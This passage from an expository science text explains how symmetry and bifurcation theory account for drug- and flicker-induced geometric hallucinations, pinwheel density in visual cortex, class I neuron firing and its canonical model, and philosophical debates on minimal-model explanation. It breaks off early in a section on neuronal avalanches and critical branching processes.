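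Now suppose the disturbance is a wave with wavelength L. Because the connections are the same everywhere, it remains a wave of the same length and only its size changes. It grows or shrinks at the rate

λ(L) = −1 + g·W(L)

where W(L) is the net feedback a crest receives from the whole wave. If the wave is very short, each neuron's connections span many crests and troughs, whose effects cancel. If it is very long, a neuron on a crest has only other crest neurons within reach, and their inhibition offsets their excitation. At intermediate wavelengths, the neuron gets excitation from its own crest while its inhibitory neighbours lie in the troughs, where they are less active than usual. Both effects help the crest to grow.

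Suppose, for example, that excitation and inhibition are equally strong overall and fall off with distance along bell curves, with widths of 1 and 3. Then

W(L) = exp(−2π²/L²) − exp(−18π²/L²)

| Wavelength L | Feedback W | Growth rate at g = 1.4 | Growth rate at g = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | −0.59 | −0.53 |
| 8.5 | 0.68 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 20 | 0.31 | −0.57 | −0.50 |
| Same change everywhere | 0 | −1 | −1 |

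As the excitability g increases, the uniform state becomes unstable at g = 1.48, and the first wave to grow has a wavelength of about 8.5 times the width of excitation. The wave stops growing when the most active neurons cannot fire much faster. Excitability is the control parameter, but it does not specify the pattern or its wavelength. The mechanism is Turing's, except that inhibition with a longer reach than excitation replaces the substance that leaks away faster in his model. The pattern in a sheet of neurons also has a spacing, which could not appear in his example of two cells that become different from each other.

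Two parts of this account rest on indirect evidence. Most long connections in V1 come from excitatory neurons, so the source of the long-range inhibition is not obvious. Bressloff and colleagues point out that about 20% of these connections end on inhibitory cells, so their net effect could become inhibitory when activity is high. Also, nobody has measured g in a hallucinating person. Ermentrout and Cowan suggest that LSD makes the cortex more excitable by silencing brainstem cells that normally inhibit it. But they cite experiments in which blocking those cells was not enough to make people hallucinate, and they assume that something else contributes.

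### What symmetry settles and what it leaves open

A wave's growth rate depends on its wavelength but not its direction, because the model sheet has no preferred direction. At the critical excitability, waves in every direction therefore become unstable together. The equation for small disturbances cannot determine which of them will appear, or in what combination.

The mathematics of symmetry narrows the range of possible patterns. The uniform state looks the same after any shift, rotation or reflection of the sheet. Ermentrout and Cowan considered patterns that keep some of this symmetry and repeat like wallpaper, and found stripes, squares, rhombuses and hexagons. Considering only repeating patterns makes the problem solvable. Bressloff and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction has no formal justification, although heated fluids and chemical reactions do usually form such patterns.

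To see what decides between stripes and squares, let A and B be the sizes of two sets of stripes at right angles, and let ε be how far the excitability is above the critical value. Close to that value,

dA/dt = A(ε − pA² − kB²)

dB/dt = B(ε − pB² − kA²)

Symmetry fixes the form of these equations. Shifting a set of stripes by half a wavelength turns A into −A and must leave the equations unchanged, so A² can appear in the brackets but A cannot. The two directions are equivalent, so both equations have the same constants. With only one set of stripes, the equations reduce to the one Haken derived for the laser.

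The outcome depends on p, which measures how strongly each set of stripes limits itself, and k, which measures how strongly it limits the other. If only the first set is present, its amplitude A settles at A² = ε/p. A weak second set then grows at the rate ε(1 − k/p). If k is greater than p, the second set dies out and the stripes are stable. If k is less than p, the second set grows until both are equally strong, producing a chequerboard. A small change in the neurons that moved k from one side of p to the other would therefore switch the pattern between stripes and a chequerboard, which may be why people describe hallucinations as a kaleidoscope of changing forms.

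Symmetry determines which patterns are possible, and the properties of the neurons determine which one appears. Bressloff and colleagues similarly call the structure of these equations universal and their coefficients model-dependent. In an ideal sheet, chance alone would set the direction of the stripes, and therefore whether a tunnel, a funnel or a spiral appears. Connections in real cortex do depend on direction, which is why Ermentrout and Cowan describe their analysis as heuristic. They note that a sheet without any rotational symmetry could at first form only stripes, not lattices.

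### Adding the angle of edges

Most cells in V1 respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle. Ermentrout and Cowan left this out, so their model produces patches of light and dark but not the thin lines of a cobweb or honeycomb. Bressloff and colleagues added it by giving every point in the sheet a set of neurons, one for each preferred angle.

They based the connections on anatomical studies of monkeys and tree shrews, small mammals related to primates. Cells less than half a millimetre apart connect to most of their neighbours. Longer connections go mainly to cells with the same preferred angle, and tend to run across the cortex in the direction of that angle. Rotating the sheet therefore preserves the wiring only if the cells' preferred angles rotate too, because otherwise the long connections would no longer run in the direction of those angles.

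This new symmetry leads to a different catalogue of patterns, some made of short line segments, with examples of all four of Klüver's classes. The patterns come in two families. In one, the segments lie along or across the direction of the underlying waves, and in the other they lie at 45° to it. Only the first family gives continuous lines like those people report.

The wiring found in anatomical studies produces the wrong family of patterns. If the long connections run strictly along the preferred angle, the segments lie at 45°. To get continuous lines, Bressloff and colleagues had to let the connections deviate from that angle by at least 45°. They suggest that V1 also contains a less directional circuit for textures and colours, and that the spread represents both circuits together. This is possible, but they widened the spread to match the hallucinations, so the match is not independent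 evidence for the wiring. The model also does not allow stable square patterns, which Ermentrout and Cowan's model did for some settings. People report seeing squares, and Bressloff and colleagues suggest these may be passing stages.

The size of the pattern also depends on the neurons. With 0.4 mm as the unit of length, the model gives a wavelength of 2π × 0.4, or about 2.5 mm (the paper gives 2.66 mm), which is within the range that people's reports imply. A cortex with connections twice as long would have the same catalogue of patterns, but with half as many repeats around the circle.

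The theory also predicts that, if the map from the eye treats lines the same way as positions, V1 labels an edge by its angle relative to the ray from the centre of gaze, not relative to the horizon. Most recordings came from cells that respond to points near the vertical line through the centre of gaze. According to Bressloff and colleagues, changes in the two angles are almost the same there, so the recordings can hardly show which angle V1 uses. They predict larger changes near the horizontal line, which imaging should be able to detect.

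Many people who have taken LSD describe a bright white light at the centre of view that bursts into a pattern within about three seconds. In V1 this would be a wave spreading at about 2.4 cm per second, which does not fit a cortical sheet that becomes unstable everywhere at once. Bressloff and colleagues suggest that activity may first rise everywhere and the pattern may form only when this activity triggers inhibition.

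### Flickering light

Experimenters can control flickering light much more precisely than a drug, and a light that fills the whole visual field evenly contains no pattern that the brain could copy. Rule, Stoffregen and Ermentrout (2011) review the older experiments in *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes*. In 1973 Remole flashed a light at rates from 5 to 40 flashes per second (Hz) and measured how bright it had to be for three people to see patterns. Two of them needed the least light at about 20 Hz, while the third was most sensitive at two rates, 10–11 Hz and 24 Hz. In a later study by Becker and Elliott, people reported honeycombs, rectangles and zigzags at 10 Hz, and spirals, rings, waves and lines at 20–30 Hz, though most patterns occurred over a wide range of rates.

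Rule and colleagues built a model to explain why the flash rate affects the pattern. The model's excitatory and inhibitory neurons have a stable resting state, but after a disturbance their activity oscillates at about 13 Hz before it dies away. Flashes at the right rate sustain the oscillation. In simulations with flashes at 9.1 Hz, the neurons at each point responded the same way to every flash, and the pattern was nearly always hexagonal. At 18.2 Hz, they responded to every second flash, with active and inactive regions changing places with each flash, and the pattern was nearly always stripes.

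Symmetry explains much of this difference. A hexagonal pattern consists of three sets of stripes at 60° to one another. With C as the size of the third set, the equation for the first is

dA/dt = A(ε − pA² − k(B² + C²)) + cBC

and the other two have the same form. In the last term, two sets of stripes reinforce the third. When all three are small, a product of two sizes is much larger than a product of three, so this term outweighs those with p and k, and hexagons appear first.

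At 18.2 Hz, however, active and inactive regions swap after every flash, which turns A, B and C into −A, −B and −C. The equation must hold for both versions of the pattern. Every term changes sign except cBC, so c must be zero, just as Landau's formula for the magnet has no odd powers of m. Hexagons then lose their advantage, and stripes are stable if k is greater than p. Symmetry does not guarantee that k is greater than p, but Rule and colleagues found that it was in their model, where they could never make hexagons stable at the higher rates.

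The results agree with Becker and Elliott's, but those were already known, and Rule and colleagues say they did not choose the 13 Hz swing arbitrarily. A riskier prediction is that, within each range of flicker rates, slower flicker should give finer patterns. Smythies reported the opposite in 1960, but Rule and colleagues note that nobody had replicated his result, so the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted.

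Brain imaging poses another difficulty. ffytche found that activity in V1 did not increase during flicker hallucinations, and that the most active area was V4, a later stage of visual processing. Rule and colleagues reply that in their model V1 becomes patterned while its average activity hardly changes. They add that the pattern is probably too fine for a scanner, and that alternating stripes would average out over time. The hexagons at about 9 Hz would not average out, because their active regions do not swap from one flash to the next. A scan with fine enough resolution during slow flicker would therefore be a fairer test of the model.

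The more recent *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population* measured how strong the hallucinations looked and found the highest contrast at 11 Hz. In its model, the cortex responds at half the flicker rate between 8 and 18 Hz. This conflicts with the model of Rule and colleagues, which responds to every flash at the lower end of that range. By the symmetry argument, a half-rate response would also remove the advantage of hexagons at 11 Hz. Recordings from small patches of V1 could distinguish the two models, because activity during 11 Hz flicker should repeat 5.5 times a second in the newer model and 11 times a second in Rule and colleagues' model.

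In the newer model, the alternating pattern gives equal evidence for leftward and rightward motion, so the perceived direction switches spontaneously, every 5.1 seconds on average. The times between switches have a long-tailed distribution, as they do for the human participants, although the shape is slightly different.

All these models depend on resonance, so regular flashes should induce hallucinations more effectively than irregular ones. *Effect of frequency and rhythmicity on flicker light-induced hallucinatory phenomena* describes a design that compares regular flicker with two irregular versions, one more irregular than the other, while keeping the total light the same. If resonance produces Klüver's forms, they should become rarer as the flashes become less regular, but formless blobs and speckle should not if they arise in the retina.

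Billock and Tsou added a small, faint pattern at the centre of a flickering field, and people then hallucinated rings or rays across the whole field. The faint pattern breaks the symmetry explicitly. We would expect such a slight cue to organise the whole field if the cortical sheet is close to an instability, where many directions are nearly equally favoured.

### Pinwheels

The mathematics applied to hallucinations, which last for seconds or minutes, may also explain a lifelong pattern, the arrangement of preferred angles across V1. To map this arrangement, researchers show an animal stripes at various angles and photograph the exposed surface of its cortex. Active tissue reflects slightly less light, so the images show which angle each spot responds to most strongly.

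In cats, ferrets and primates, the preferred angle changes smoothly over most of the surface and returns to the same value after roughly a millimetre. At some points, called pinwheels, all the angles meet like the spokes of a wheel. In 2010 Matthias Kaschube and colleagues compared the maps of ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates. They multiplied the number of pinwheels per unit area by Λ², where Λ is the distance after which the same angle recurs. This gives the average number of pinwheels in a square of side Λ, which can be compared between animals whose columns differ in size. It was close to π in all three species.

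A shared number is stronger evidence for a common explanation than a similar shape would be. According to *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, the species differ in pinwheel density by at most a few per cent, and they also share several other measures of how the pinwheels are arranged. Cats later turned out to be very similar. The method requires an accurate value for the spacing Λ, because a 5% error in Λ changes the density by about 10%.

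Geometry alone does not fix the pinwheel density at π. A map is easier to analyse if one replaces the preferred angle φ at each point with two quantities, X = r cos 2φ and Y = r sin 2φ, where r is how strongly the cells there prefer that angle. The angle is doubled because an edge looks the same after half a turn. A pinwheel lies wherever X and Y are both zero.

| Map | Pinwheels per Λ² |
|---|---|
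| Preferred angle turns steadily in one direction | 0 |
| Square lattice, with X = cos(2πx/Λ) and Y = cos(2πy/Λ) | 4 |
| Random mixture of waves, all of wavelength Λ | π = 3.14 |
| Random mixture of waves, with a 20% spread in 2π/wavelength | 3.27 |

In the square lattice, X and Y each vanish twice per wavelength, which gives 2 × 2 pinwheels in a square one wavelength wide. For the random mixtures, by a standard result, the average number of pinwheels per unit area is the mean of q² divided by 4π, where q is 2π divided by the wavelength. If every wave has wavelength Λ, this is (2π/Λ)²/(4π) = π/Λ². A spread of wavelengths raises the mean of q² and therefore the density.

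Kaschube and colleagues explain the number by self-organisation. In their models, the young cortex starts with no preferred angle at any place, and interactions between neurons amplify waves of difference with a particular spacing, as in the hallucination models. If the neurons suppress one another mainly over long distances, many waves in different directions survive together and form an irregular map with close to π pinwheels per Λ². Without such suppression, the models do not reproduce the observed layouts. They also showed that long connections between neurons with related preferred angles could provide this suppression.

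The density in the table cannot by itself distinguish the cortical maps from a random mixture of waves with a single wavelength, which would have exactly the same value, but the other measures can. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* describes the arrangement of pinwheels as irregular and non-repeating, but statistically different both from points scattered at random and from the pinwheels of a random map.

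This matters for a rival explanation in which the cortex does not organise itself. On that view, each cell in V1 receives signals from a few nearby cells in the retina, and the chance positions of those retinal cells determine which angle it prefers. Neighbouring V1 cells share some inputs, so they prefer similar angles without having to influence each other. If such wiring produces a nearly random map, the measured arrangements are evidence against this explanation.

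### Body size, ancestry and rodents

In 2012 Meng and colleagues challenged the claim of a universal design and conjectured that pinwheel density scales with body and brain size. The original team replied in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns"* (Keil, Kaschube and colleagues, 2012) that their data did not support the conjecture. The data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes in two groups of mammals, one that includes cats and ferrets and another that includes primates and tree shrews. The team accepts that size may constrain how visual circuits evolve, but denies that it determines the layout.

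Later data from very small and very large animals help to test this. The mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, has orientation columns with pinwheels. Its columns have not shrunk in proportion to its brain, and its pinwheel density agrees with π. The red-rumped agouti, a rodent of several kilograms, has no regular columns. Schmidt and Wolf conclude in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?* that the two layouts are distinct and that neither body size, brain size nor the number of neurons determines which one an animal has.

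Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, still find that the number of neurons matters. They calculate that each pinwheel has about 30,000 neurons in every species with maps, and that animals with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels have no pinwheels. These figures put the threshold for a map at about nine million neurons in V1. A rodent above this threshold without a map, or a primate below it with one, would contradict them. A constant number of neurons per pinwheel would explain why columns are wider where neurons are sparser, but not why the pinwheel density is π, because a square lattice with four pinwheels per Λ² could also have 30,000 neurons per pinwheel.

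The clearest exception to π so far is the tammar wallaby, a marsupial. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports a mean pinwheel density of 2.62 (standard deviation 0.40) in six wallabies, compared with 3.09 in cats. The wallaby mean is about three standard errors below π, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though six animals is a small sample. If the researchers underestimated the column spacing by 9%, the true density would be π. If 2.62 is right, π holds only for some mammals, and the theory would have to explain the exception, as Wilson's does for iron.

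The wallaby also affects the argument from evolution. Ferrets and primates could have inherited both their maps and the density from a common ancestor, but if their maps arose independently and ended up with the same number, a general mechanism becomes much more likely. *Random Wiring* favours independent origins, because the species with the common design belong to branches that separated early in the history of placental mammals. Rodents and rabbits are more closely related to primates than cats are, yet lack maps, so either their ancestors lost them or maps arose at least twice. Marsupials such as the wallaby separated from all these animals much earlier, so including the wallaby raises the number of independent origins required to at least three, whereas a single origin still requires only one loss.

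In rodents and rabbits, neurons with different preferred angles are mixed together like salt and pepper. Individual neurons still prefer particular angles, so an animal does not need a map to detect edges. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) points out that the main models explain maps chiefly by interactions within the cortex, and examines other possible influences, including how far apart the eyes point, how many cells V1 has, how cells are distributed in the retina, how signals reach the cortex, and ancestry.

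A model of self-organisation can accommodate the lack of a patterned map in rodents by assuming that the interactions between their neurons are too weak or too unselective to make the unpatterned state unstable. This assumption needs separate evidence, because symmetry determines which maps can form but not which animals form them. The best test would be to change these interactions directly. If long-range suppression produces the common design, weakening it in young ferrets before their maps form should change the arrangement of the pinwheels and move their density away from π. If chance wiring from the retina sets the preferred angles, the same treatment should have little effect on the map.

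## Why different neurons start firing in the same way

Cats, ferrets and galagos have the same density of pinwheels in their visual cortex, and single neurons share a pattern of behaviour across a much wider range of animals. In 1948 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin passed steady currents of various strengths into single nerve fibres from crabs and recorded how often they fired. He found three classes of fibre. A class I fibre fires very slowly when the current is barely strong enough to make it fire, and its rate rises smoothly as the current increases. A class II fibre starts abruptly at a higher rate, which changes little as the current increases. A class III fibre does not keep firing while the current lasts.

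Class I interested Hodgkin most because it occurred in so many animals. Ross (2015) reports in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that researchers later found it in crustacean motor neurons, the rat hippocampus and most neurons of the mammalian cortex.

These cells can all fire at arbitrarily low rates, which is surprising because they are built so differently. A neuron's membrane contains channels, proteins that let particular ions through and that open or close depending on the voltage across the membrane. When a current raises the voltage far enough, sodium channels open quickly, sodium ions rush in and the voltage rises sharply. Potassium channels open a little later and bring it back down. This brief pulse is called a spike. Biologists know of more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel,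 in densities that vary along the membrane.

### A bottleneck before each spike

When the input current is too weak to make it fire, a neuron of this kind has a resting voltage, which is an attractor. The currents into and out of the cell also balance at a somewhat higher voltage, but this balance is unstable, and a push beyond that voltage sets off a spike. Increasing the input current moves the two voltages closer together. They merge at a critical input current, and above it neither exists. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation.

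Let V be the voltage and J the current that the experimenter supplies, and suppose that the merger happens at the voltage V* and the current Jc. At that point the voltage is not changing, so dV/dt is zero. The curve of dV/dt against V only just touches zero there, so its slope is zero too. The first terms that remain nearby are

dV/dt ≈ k(J − Jc) + q(V − V*)²

where k and q are positive constants that depend on the cell's channels. Measuring voltage as x = q(V − V*) and current as I = kq(J − Jc) removes the constants and leaves the normal form of this bifurcation:

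dx/dt = I + x²

The control parameter is I, the current above threshold. When I is negative, x rests at −√(−I), and the point of no return is at +√(−I). When I is positive, x always rises, but it creeps through the region near zero, where its speed is only I. Suppose that a spike occurs when x has become very large, and that x then starts again from far below zero. The time between spikes is

T = ∫ dx/(I + x²) = π/√I

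and the firing rate is √I/π. Quadrupling the current above threshold doubles the rate, and there is no lowest rate, because the passage near zero takes longer and longer as I approaches zero. Lecture notes from the University of Nottingham remark that Hodgkin apparently knew this equation already and used it to fit some of his data.

Two cells with different channels will have different values of Jc, V*, k and q. They will start firing at different currents, and one may speed up much more than the other. But near threshold, both cells' firing rates grow as the square root of the amount by which the current exceeds Jc.

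Real voltages do not go to infinity, so the table compares the formula with a cell that spikes when x reaches 1 and then resets to −1.

| I | Time between spikes, π/√I | Time for x to go from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.04 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.01 | 31.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.0025 | 62.8 | 60.8 |

Close to threshold, the two times differ by about two units, however long the interval is. Whatever the channels do during the spike takes a roughly fixed time, which matters less as the wait gets longer, so most molecular differences have no effect on how the rate rises from zero. Far from threshold, they do. For the cell in the last column, raising I from 0.25 to 1 multiplies the rate by 2.8 rather than 2.

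### From many models to one

Realistic models of neurons have many variables, so describing a neuron with only one needs justification. In the early 1960s Richard FitzHugh simplified Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse. Sodium channels respond so fast that he could replace their state with the value it was approaching, just as Haken eliminated the fast variables of the laser. This leaves the voltage and a slower variable for recovery. Close to the bifurcation, movement along one direction is much slower than all other movement, so the model needs only x, the position along that direction.

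Bard Ermentrout, who had earlier modelled hallucinations with Jack Cowan, and Nancy Kopell published the equation in 1986 in a different form:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Substituting x = tan(θ/2) and writing r for I turns one version into the other. The advantage of θ is that it is an angle, which goes once round a circle as x runs from minus infinity to infinity. The neuron spikes each time θ passes 180°. At that moment θ moves at a speed of 2 whatever the current is, so the current only affects how long the neuron takes to reach a spike.

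Ermentrout and Kopell were studying neurons that fire in bursts. Izhikevich (2007) writes in *Simple Models* that he and Frank Hoppensteadt proved in 1997 that a change of variables converts every class I system into this equation. Neuroscientists therefore call the equation the canonical model of class I, or the theta neuron.

The proof assumes that two voltages merge and that, after each spike, the neuron returns to the low side of the bottleneck and has to pass through it again. If x restarts at 0.2 instead of −1, it needs only 1/0.2 − 1/1 = 4 units of time to reach 1, even at I = 0, so the cell cannot fire more slowly than once every four units. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* gives an example with a two-variable version of Hodgkin and Huxley's model. Making the recovery variable slightly faster leaves the resting states unchanged, but the voltage now bypasses the bottleneck after a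 spike, so the model changes from class I to class II.

The square-root law also fails if the cell tires. In many neurons each spike adds to a slow current that opposes further firing. If this current is on average g times the firing rate f, then

f = √(I − gf)/π

When f is small, this gives f ≈ I/g. The rate still starts from zero, so Hodgkin would have put the cell in class I, but quadrupling the current now roughly quadruples the rate. Ross points out that models of class I leave out this adaptation.

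Some neurons never meet these conditions. Stellate cells, which help control the flow of signals into and out of the hippocampus, show small voltage oscillations at 5 to 15 Hz before they fire. In Izhikevich's model, their resting state becomes unstable without merging with another state, and the oscillations around it grow. Mitral cells, in the smell system, have two resting voltages about 10 mV apart. Each cell can oscillate around the higher one but not the lower one. In *An Organizing Center in a Planar Model of Neuronal Excitability*, Franci, Drion and Sepulchre distinguish five types of excitability instead of three, and link the two new types to channels, such as calcium channels, whose opening can reinforce a rise in voltage.

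So some molecular details matter. Changing the speed of recovery can move a cell from one class to another, but swapping one potassium channel for another of similar speed may only change k and q.

The square-root law is a theorem about models and is hard to check in living cells. It holds only near threshold, where the wait between spikes is long and random fluctuations often trigger a spike early. Noise also makes the average rate of a class II cell rise smoothly instead of jumping, so the two classes look more alike. Another prediction of the equation needs less precision to test. A small push that raises x by ε shortens the wait by about ε/(I + x²), which is always positive and is largest when x is zero, halfway between two spikes. An excitatory push should therefore bring the next spike forward no matter when the push arrives. Neurons that start to fire through growing oscillations can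 fire later if the push is badly timed.

### One neuron or many

Ross uses this case to argue against Kaplan and Craver's requirement that an explanatory model's variables correspond to features of the mechanism. In the canonical model, r is an input from outside the cell and θ describes what the cell as a whole is doing. Neither corresponds to an ion channel or anything else that produces spikes. Craver has called models that merely link inputs to outputs "complete black boxes". Ross replies that the canonical model still explains something, because it is part of a proof that cells with different channels must behave alike.

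It is less clear that the model fails the requirement. In the simplest case, x is the membrane voltage on a different scale, and voltage is part of any mechanistic account of a spike. The term x² also represents a real process, since above the bottleneck a rise in voltage opens channels that raise the voltage further. Ross quotes Kaplan as saying that only one variable needs to correspond to a component. By that standard, the canonical model probably meets the requirement for each individual neuron.

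But Ross has a better argument, which concerns the question the model answers. The philosopher Robert Batterman distinguishes between asking why something happens in a particular case and asking why it happens in many different cases. An explanation of why a certain cell in a rat's hippocampus fires slowly will mention that cell's channels. But it can't explain why this cell, a crab's motor neuron and a human cortical neuron all fire slowly near threshold, because the other two have different channels.

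The reduction settles whether a cell with a new combination of channels will behave in the same way as the others, provided the cell meets its conditions. A mechanist could instead explain each cell separately and say that these explanations together account for the agreement, but even a hundred of them would leave it unclear what a new cell would do. Neuroscientists already consider this difference when choosing models. Izhikevich, for example, recommends simple models for simulating large networks and detailed models of the channels for studying a single neuron.

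### Zooming in

Ross takes the idea of a minimal model from Batterman and Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Their main example is a toy fluid whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When several particles collide so that their momenta cancel, they all turn by 60°. Although no real fluid is like this, the average motion of thousands of these particles closely resembles the flow of water through a pipe.

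Most philosophers would say the toy explains the water because the two share certain features. Batterman and Rice think this leaves out the important part, which is showing that their many differences do not matter. For fluids, they rely on the renormalisation group, Wilson's method of averaging over blocks and rescaling. Systems that end up with the same description after many rounds form a universality class. If the toy and the water are in the same class, one can use the toy to study the water.

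Nobody averages over blocks to derive the canonical model. But the same idea works if one zooms in on the bottleneck. Suppose that a realistic neuron has an additional term:

dx/dt = I + x² + cx³

Magnify x by two and measure time in units twice as long, so that y = 2x and s = t/2. The equation becomes

dy/ds = 4I + y² + (c/2)y³

Each round leaves the squared term unchanged and halves the cubic term, so after ten rounds the cubic term is about a thousand times weaker. Higher powers fade even faster. Only I grows, which is why the cell has to start close to threshold. The square-root law also follows without an integral. Once the cubic term is negligible, each round quadruples I and halves the interval as measured in the new units, so a cell with four times the current must fire twice as fast.

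Landau's simple approach of keeping only the first few terms fails for magnets because fluctuations of every size affect one another near the critical point. A single neuron near threshold has one slow variable, so the simple approach gives the right answer if the noise is weak. This makes the agreement between neurons less remarkable than the agreement between magnets and fluids, since almost any smooth curve that touches zero looks like a parabola from close up. The neuron's equation, unlike those for fingers and swarms, does not require two equivalent sides. A square root in the firing rate is therefore good evidence that two voltages merge on the path of the spike, but we can infer little else about the cell from it.

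### What does the explaining?

One of Marc Lange's objections in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) is that if a toy fluid explains water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should equally explain the toy fluid. Scientists don't explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system, so belonging to the same class does not show how the model explains anything.

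*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain a pattern that occurs in many systems, and they explain it by the procedure that sorts systems into classes, not by the model itself. This fits the neuron case well, since Ross concedes that the canonical model on its own might be only a description, and attributes the explanation to the model together with the steps that derive it from the detailed models.

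Lange also argues that belonging to the same universality class is itself a common feature, which would make Batterman and Rice's account one of the kind they reject. For example, every class I neuron that the theorem covers has a resting voltage that merges with a threshold, and a spike that leads back past the place where they merged. The behaviour depends on these common features, and it seems to me hard to describe the explanation without mentioning them.

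Povich (2016) accepts this conclusion and builds on it in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. On Povich's view, a model explains an outcome if it correctly represents what the outcome depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. We test this by checking whether we can use the model to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The canonical model lets us answer some of these. For example, the cell would have a minimum firing rate if the spike led back to the other side of the bottleneck.

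Povich also objects that the renormalisation group shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. This is less of a problem for the neuron, where one can watch the cubic term shrink and see that the long wait in the bottleneck causes this. But Povich is right that the renormalisation group does not explain why water flows equally easily in all directions while liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped, do not. Explaining that requires studying the molecules. Similarly, Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich's proof does not explain why so many neurons meet its conditions.

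In 2013 Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued that mechanistic explanations often bring out a system's organisation by leaving out details. On this reading, class I cells share a causal arrangement in which a fast process drives the voltage up and a slower one pulls it back far enough. Many combinations of channels can play these two roles. This describes the cells reasonably well, and it makes the mechanist's position more flexible than the demand for ever more detail that Ross attacks. But mechanists still need the mathematics to show that the arrangement produces arbitrarily low rates, and that nothing else about the channels affects the square-root relation.

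The dispute is now partly about labels. Ross's later survey, *Explanation in Biology*, lists minimal models as one of three main types of non-causal, mathematical explanation, and gives neural firing as an example. Ross sees a growing consensus that such explanations are legitimate, though philosophers still disagree about how they work. Aditya Jha and colleagues dissented in 2024, arguing that supposedly mathematical explanations are really causal because they depend on contingent facts about causes. Neural firing gives some support to both sides, because mathematics shows that every cell which returns to the low side of the bottleneck near threshold obeys the same law, but it is a contingent fact that a crab's nerve fibre returns there.

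### Shared mathematics and shared usefulness

Different neurons can also behave alike because the same behaviour is useful to all of them. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues this about canonical neural computations, which are operations that occur in many parts of the nervous system. The best-known is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of neurons. If a neuron has an input of 10 in a group whose total is 40, and the constant is 10, its response is 10/50 = 0.20. If every input becomes ten times stronger, the response only rises to 100/410 = 0.24. The response therefore depends mainly on the neuron's share of the total input and only slightly on the overall strength.

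Researchers have found normalisation in the visual cortex of mammals and in the smell system of flies, and different circuits can carry it out. Chirimuuta argues that the operation is so common because it codes information efficiently, and that examining the circuits does little to explain this. Normalisation lets neurons make good use of their limited range of responses. In simulations of the fly's smell system, it also made different neurons' responses less alike, so they repeated less information.

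Class I firing has a different explanation. Any cell with the right bifurcation has to follow the square-root law near threshold, whether or not this helps the animal, whereas no theorem forces unrelated circuits to normalise their inputs. But usefulness might help to explain why so many neurons have this bifurcation. A class I cell can signal a weak current by firing slowly, while a class II cell cannot fire below its minimum rate. If selection favours the ability to fire slowly, neurons should have ways of keeping it. One could test this by blocking some of a cell's potassium channels for several days and seeing whether it adjusts the others until it can fire slowly again.

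## Neuronal avalanches and the critical brain hypothesis

A neuron that fires may make other neurons fire, and those may set off more. According to the critical brain hypothesis, brains stay close to a phase transition between activity that soon dies out and activity that sustains itself. The hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that brain activity is scale-free, with bursts of every size. The second is that it is scale-free because brains are near a critical point. The third and boldest is that being near a critical point explains how brains process information, learn and remember.

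### How large a cascade gets

The simplest model of a spreading burst is a branching process. One unit becomes active and activates σ others on average, each of those activates σ more, and so on. If σ is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade is

1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + … = 1/(1 − σ)

The control parameter is σ, the average number of neurons that each active neuron activates, and its critical value is 1. Below 1 (the subcritical range), all cascades end, and the average size of a cascade started by one neuron is 10 at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. Some cascades never end when σ is above 1 (the supercritical range).

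Most cascades are much smaller than the average and a few are much larger. The table assumes that each unit could activate many others, each with a small probability.

| σ | Mean size | Standard deviation of size | Size above which cascades become very rare, 2/(1 − σ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 20,000 |

Below the cut-off size in the last column, the probability of a cascade of size s falls roughly as s^(−3/2), so a cascade of twice the size is about 2.8 times rarer. The cut-off grows as 1/(1 − σ)², as *Critical Scaling and Metabolic Regulation in a Ginzburg–Landau Theory of Cognitive Dynamics* (2026) also states. At σ = 1 there is no cut-off, and the power law covers all sizes.

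The exponent 3/2 comes from a random walk. We can keep a list of active units whose effects we have not yet counted. At each step, we cross one unit off and add the units it activates. When σ is 1, the length of the list follows a random walk that on average neither grows nor shrinks. The cascade ends when the list is empty, and the chance that such a walk first reaches zero at step s falls as s^(−3/2).

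At σ = 1, the chance that a cascade survives for T generations falls as 1/T, so the chance that it lasts exactly T generations falls as 1/T². The average number of active units, counting cascades that have died out, stays at 1 in every generation, so surviving cascades must have an average number of active units proportional to T. Their total size over T generations is then proportional to T². The simplest critical branching process therefore has exponents of 3/2 for size, 2 for duration, and 2 for the growth of average size with duration.

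### Avalanches in a dish

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported bursts of this kind in pieces of rat cortex. They laid the tissue on 60 electrodes, arranged in an eight-by-eight grid with the corners missing. Some of the tissue had matured in culture and was active without stimulation. The rest was freshly cut and, according to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, stayed silent until the researchers added two drugs, one that excites neurons and one that imitates dopamine.

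Each electrode picks up the local field potential, a combined electrical signal from many nearby neurons. Researchers count an electrode as active when its signal crosses a threshold, and divide time into bins of a few milliseconds. *Time-dependent branching processes* describes a neuronal avalanche as an unbroken run of bins, each with at least one active electrode, with an empty bin before and after.

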